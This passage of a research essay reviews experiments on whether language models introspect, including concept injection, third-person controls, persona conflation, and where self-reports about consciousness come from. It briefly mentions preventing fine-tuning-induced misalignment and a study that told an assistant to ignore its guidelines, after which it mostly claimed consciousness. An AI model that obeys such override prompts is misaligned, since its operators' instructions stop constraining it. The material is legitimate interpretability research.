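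Nadaf's results suggest the same caution. Removing the persona subspace throughout training prevented misalignment completely, but removing it from an already misaligned model while it answered eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may not have depended on that subspace, or the later intervention may have been weaker. Preventing weight updates along the same directions made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). However, the vector for safe choices in Gemma was close to ordinary words for caution, so the trained and written versions of a simple trait may still overlap.

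The common drift also makes leakage harder to detect in activations. Fine-tuning on almost anything will change the activations at Maria's name, and any two fine-tuned models will look somewhat alike. Measurements inside the network therefore need the control fine-tune as much as questionnaire scores do.

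## Using third-person controls in tests of self-awareness

Training a trait into a model changes its activations in many places, so it is hard to tell what a later self-description depends on. With concept injection, researchers can switch a state on and off. They add a steering vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. The text of the conversation is the same with and without the vector, so the model can't get the answer from it. But the model might give the same answer if asked about somebody else.

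### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For each of 50 words, he asked Claude models to "Tell me about" the word and recorded their activations at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector $v_c$ for the concept. Injecting it at layer $\ell$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the activation there to

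$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_c.$$

The model reads a short conversation in which a researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into its neural network and promises to do so on half the trials. The model's reply is "Ok." The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

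Another AI system graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last rule, a model could write "amphitheaters" for no reason and then pass by noticing the stray word in its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without injection.

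To check whether the vectors just make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also considered that a vector for bread might make the model more likely to talk about bread, which it could do by claiming to detect a thought about it. When the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still claimed a detection in 18% of 50 trials.

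### Asking about another model

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The rates below are shares of coherent answers, averaged over injection strengths.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
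| Highest rate of naming the right concept | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

With so few trials without injection, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. Both rates are still far below the best detection rates.

Lederman and Mahowald then added a third-person control. They gave the model a transcript in which a researcher asks another AI about injected thoughts. The transcript ends before that AI answers. They then asked the model whether the researcher had injected a thought into the other AI. As before, they injected the vector into the model that was answering. Nothing in the transcript shows what happened to the other AI, so the model has no grounds for saying yes.

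At many layers, both models said yes roughly as often when asked about the other AI as when asked about themselves. This looks like persona conflation, since each model describes itself and the other AI in the same way even though only the model itself contains an injected vector. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that at these layers the injection causes a bias towards yes that is specific to this kind of prompt.

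Lindsey's check would have missed this bias. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the check with 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. Of the questions Qwen answered "no" before injection, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" had a clearly higher rate of "yes" answers afterwards, at 22.7%. A control question about penguins is too different from the test question to show what the model will say about injected thoughts in general.

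### Hands and a cow

Qwen's first-person answers differed from its third-person answers mainly with strong injections at layers 20 to 35. Lederman and Mahowald call the gap between the first-person and third-person rates the first-person advantage. If neither question produces false alarms, this gap is the same quantity as $\Delta_{\text{self}}-\Delta_{\text{other}}$ in a fine-tuning experiment.

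They tested some of these settings with claims that should always be false. In one version, the researcher claims they can give the model the sensation of having hands and asks whether it has hands it can feel. With the strongest injection at layer 30, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. In another, the question is whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers with the same injection, but never without an injection.

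Both rates were lower than the rate at which Qwen claimed to detect a thought in itself, so Lederman and Mahowald still find an introspective effect at these layers. Compared with the 53.9% average for layer 30, the hands claim appears about half as often and the cow claim about a third as often. (These ratios are rough, because the average covers all strengths and the other two figures come from the strongest.)

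They suggest that injection makes the model somewhat more willing to accept unusual claims, especially plausible ones, and that this pattern is consistent with some genuine access to its internal states. However, a model with no such access could show the same pattern if injection merely weakened its tendency to say no, because the most plausible claim would still get the most yes answers. The injection claim is the most plausible one, since a researcher can inject a vector into a network but can't give it hands, and the claim about the cow is absurd. A better control would ask about someone else to whom the same thing could just as easily have happened.

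Lederman and Mahowald also looked for signs of detection in trials where the model denied detecting anything. They converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. In the middle layers, injection made "yes" much more probable relative to "no". For ordinary questions whose answer is no, injection tended to make "yes" less probable. The model may therefore detect some injections internally without reporting them in its answer. But the comparison was again with ordinary questions, so it doesn't rule out a bias specific to prompts about injection.

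### A confound in the third-person control

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the first-person advantage as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model doesn't have to infer its state from other evidence. They later found that their third-person control differed from the first-person prompt in length and format, as well as in whom it was about. The first-person question comes at the end of a short conversation, while the third-person prompt quotes that whole conversation inside one long message.

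To find out which difference mattered, they wrote long first-person prompts that quoted the same conversation but described it as one between the researcher and "yourself". At the early layers, the rate of yes answers was about as low as in the third-person condition. It was also low for a version that told the model to answer based on its current internals. Prompt length could therefore explain most of the gap that had looked like direct access.

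This also weakens the first-person result. If a model can detect an injected thought, it should still be able to do so when the conversation is quoted and it is asked about it afterwards. The ability might be real but fragile, or the original prompt might be unusually likely to produce yes answers.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried a short third-person prompt, in which the researcher asks Qwen to detect thoughts injected into another AI called Chat. This prompt produced many more yes answers than the long third-person prompt, but often still significantly fewer than the first-person prompt. This is probably their fairest comparison, because injecting a thought into Chat is as plausible as injecting one into Qwen. They say the remaining gap supports their earlier view, but they are less confident in it than before. The results depend heavily on wording, and the prompt gave Chat a speaker role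 that isn't part of the normal chat format.

### Noticing something without knowing what or where

The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald call the detection content-agnostic, meaning the model can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying it.

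Their other experiments support the idea that detecting a thought is separate from naming it. When they replaced the model's "Ok." with the injected word, such as "Bread.", Qwen's detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points, but its rate of naming the right concept rose by up to 17.7. When they stopped the injection before the model started to answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in an answer than wrong ones. The model may report a detection first and name the right concept only after the vector has steered its output toward that concept.

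A model may detect that something is unusual without identifying where it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody changes its activations. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. In Lindsey's design, something is unusual in exactly the trials where somebody changed the model's activations, so his success rate can't show which of the two the model detected.

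The gaslight and third-person conditions show similar errors. In the gaslight condition, the model reports something unusual in the prompt as an injection. In the third-person condition, it seems to report an unusual state of its own as somebody else's. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual state can itself be introspection. On its criteria, the change must be internal, the report must depend on it, and the report must be more than a direct translation of the change into words. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't require the model to correctly locate what it detected.

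Smaller models may not report even that much. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. He compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. Over 11,216 paired trials, the probability that an altered run got a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting half, was about 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

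In two of the models, a linear probe detected from the activations whether Ferrara had intervened, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. A model that he fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 200 of its test trials correctly. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was noticeably lower after an intervention. A model can therefore fail to report a change that is reflected in its activations and sometimes in its stated confidence.

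### What counts as introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a fairly light requirement for introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

They illustrate it with two examples. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, and it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They don't count this as introspection because the model was most likely imitating what human writers say. They also asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals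 on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and correctly answered "low". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues object to this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose somebody takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can now say correctly whether she has a fever, and her temperature caused the reading, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. On their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less, assuming the outsider has no special knowledge of the situation.

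They also repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Other models judged the same sentences as accurately as the model that had written them, but neither the original model nor the others did better than chance.

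Lindsey's definition also excludes the elephant example, in which Gemini had to read its own sentence. He requires the internal state to influence the report without passing through text the model has already written, just as a person can tell she is hungry without watching how much she eats (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026).

The two requirements treat conflation differently. Comșa and Shanahan's requirement fits theories on which people understand themselves with the same abilities they use to understand others. If a model does this, it may well make similar mistakes about both, and an accurate self-report could still count as introspection. A model with privileged access can still conflate itself with other people, because researchers test for privileged access by asking another model about this one, and for conflation by asking this model about somebody else.

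A model can have privileged access to a change in its own state and still attribute the change to the wrong individual. In concept injection, for example, an outside model that sees only the conversation can't know about the injected vector, so a model that detects the vector has used information the outside model doesn't have. The same model may then say that another AI contains an injected thought.

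Whether a model meets Song and colleagues' requirement depends on what the third party is allowed to use. A linear probe takes little compute to run, and Ferrara's probes detected interventions that the models couldn't report. A third party with such a probe might do better than the model, in which case the model would fail the requirement. But building the probe requires labelled examples of interventions, which may count as special knowledge.

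The evidence on privileged access outside injection experiments is also divided. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes the question as still under debate. Its experiments don't settle the question, because they don't include a different model trained to predict the same reports.

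### Where the words came from

Šekrst draws on the philosophy of testimony. A report that it is raining is evidence about the weather only if the weather is part of the reason for the report. A recording made yesterday of someone saying the same words is not evidence about today's weather. She argues that a model's statement about itself is likewise evidence only if it is about the model that produced it and the state it describes helped produce it.

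She found a different cause for statements such as "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness". The phrase "as an AI language model" doesn't appear in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of training text. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a more recent collection, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used to turn the open model OLMo 2 into an assistant.

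The probability OLMo gave to "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" rose from 0.0013 to 0.2461 after training on these dialogues. Later training rewarded answers that people preferred, but those people couldn't see the model's internal states, so nothing in this process would have detected false denials.

The argument applies equally to claims of consciousness. When she told the finished assistant to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of its 25 replies said it was conscious. Neither a claim nor a denial is good evidence about whether it is conscious. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so these results don't show how a much larger assistant would respond.

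She proposes three requirements for accepting a self-report as evidence. First, the report should stay the same when the framing of the question changes. Second, "I" should refer to the model under every framing. Third, either training did not install the report as a default answer, or researchers have shown that the report depends on an internal state. They must be able to identify that state without relying on its tendency to produce such reports. She accepts Lindsey's experiment as a limited example of such dependence.

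A model fine-tuned to make risky choices meets the last requirement better than a chatbot that denies having feelings. Its training examples never call it a risk-taker, and the vector that changed the model's self-description in Wang and colleagues' experiments came from training on risky choices alone. The self-description therefore seems to depend on something other than a learned sentence about itself.

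But none of her requirements concerns what the model says about other people, so a model could meet all three and still attribute the same love of gambling to Maria. The third-person control would reveal this, but checking provenance alone would not.

### Does conflation refute self-knowledge?

The best argument for third-person controls rests on the difference between knowing something about a person and knowing that you are that person. Šekrst cites the philosopher John Perry's example of a shopper with a torn sack of sugar, who may know that the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess without realising "I am making a mess". If he declared that every shopper in the building had a torn sack, he would be right about himself, but only because he had said the same about everyone. Similarly, a model that describes itself, Maria and a stranger as gamblers may be right about itself only because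 it describes everyone that way.

The best reply is that the model's answer may still depend on its own state. Qwen said yes about the cow in 16.3% of coherent answers with an injection and never without one, so even this absurd answer is evidence of an injection, though not evidence about the cow. Similarly, a model that calls everyone a gambler only after learning to gamble gives an experimenter some information about itself, even though it is wrong about other people.

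People who show the false consensus effect overestimate how many others share their choices, but they still know what they chose. A model could likewise represent its own tendency correctly and assume that others share it.

As the reply says, conflation doesn't refute self-knowledge, but it does make the self-report much weaker evidence for it. We have other reasons to think that people know what they have chosen, whereas the self-report was meant to be the reason to think the fine-tuned model does. A general shift towards risk-taking answers could produce the same report. If the model's score for itself rises more than its score for others, a uniform shift could explain the rise common to both scores but not the extra rise. Even the extra rise might come from the model answering in character as a gambler.

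A self-description that changes while the behaviour it describes stays the same would be better evidence against self-knowledge. The models that Weckauff and colleagues first trained to claim consciousness came close to this, since their self-ratings changed much more than their behaviour.

### What each result permits

The table assumes that the trained behaviour really changed, that the questions differ only in whom they are about, and that the researchers have subtracted the effects of a control fine-tune. "All AIs change" means the scores rise for the model, AI assistants in general and other named AIs, but not for people. This pattern could reflect a generic answer about AI or a reasonable inference from one assistant to similar ones. If no scores change, Ferrara's results are a reason to examine the activations before concluding that the model has no information about its new behaviour.

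| Result after training | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-description changes | The model's self-description follows its new tendency, and a general shift in its descriptions doesn't explain this. | The model has privileged access to the tendency. It may be answering in character, and another model with the same evidence might predict it equally well. |
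| Everyone's description changes | Training affected how the model describes individuals in general, and its description of itself may be correct. | The self-report shows knowledge of the model in particular. |
| All AIs change, but people don't | The model distinguishes AIs from people when it attributes the trait. | The model knows how it differs from other AI assistants. |
| Nobody's description changes, though behaviour did | The model doesn't report the new tendency in response to these questions. | The model contains no information about the tendency, or its behaviour is unchanged because its self-description is. |
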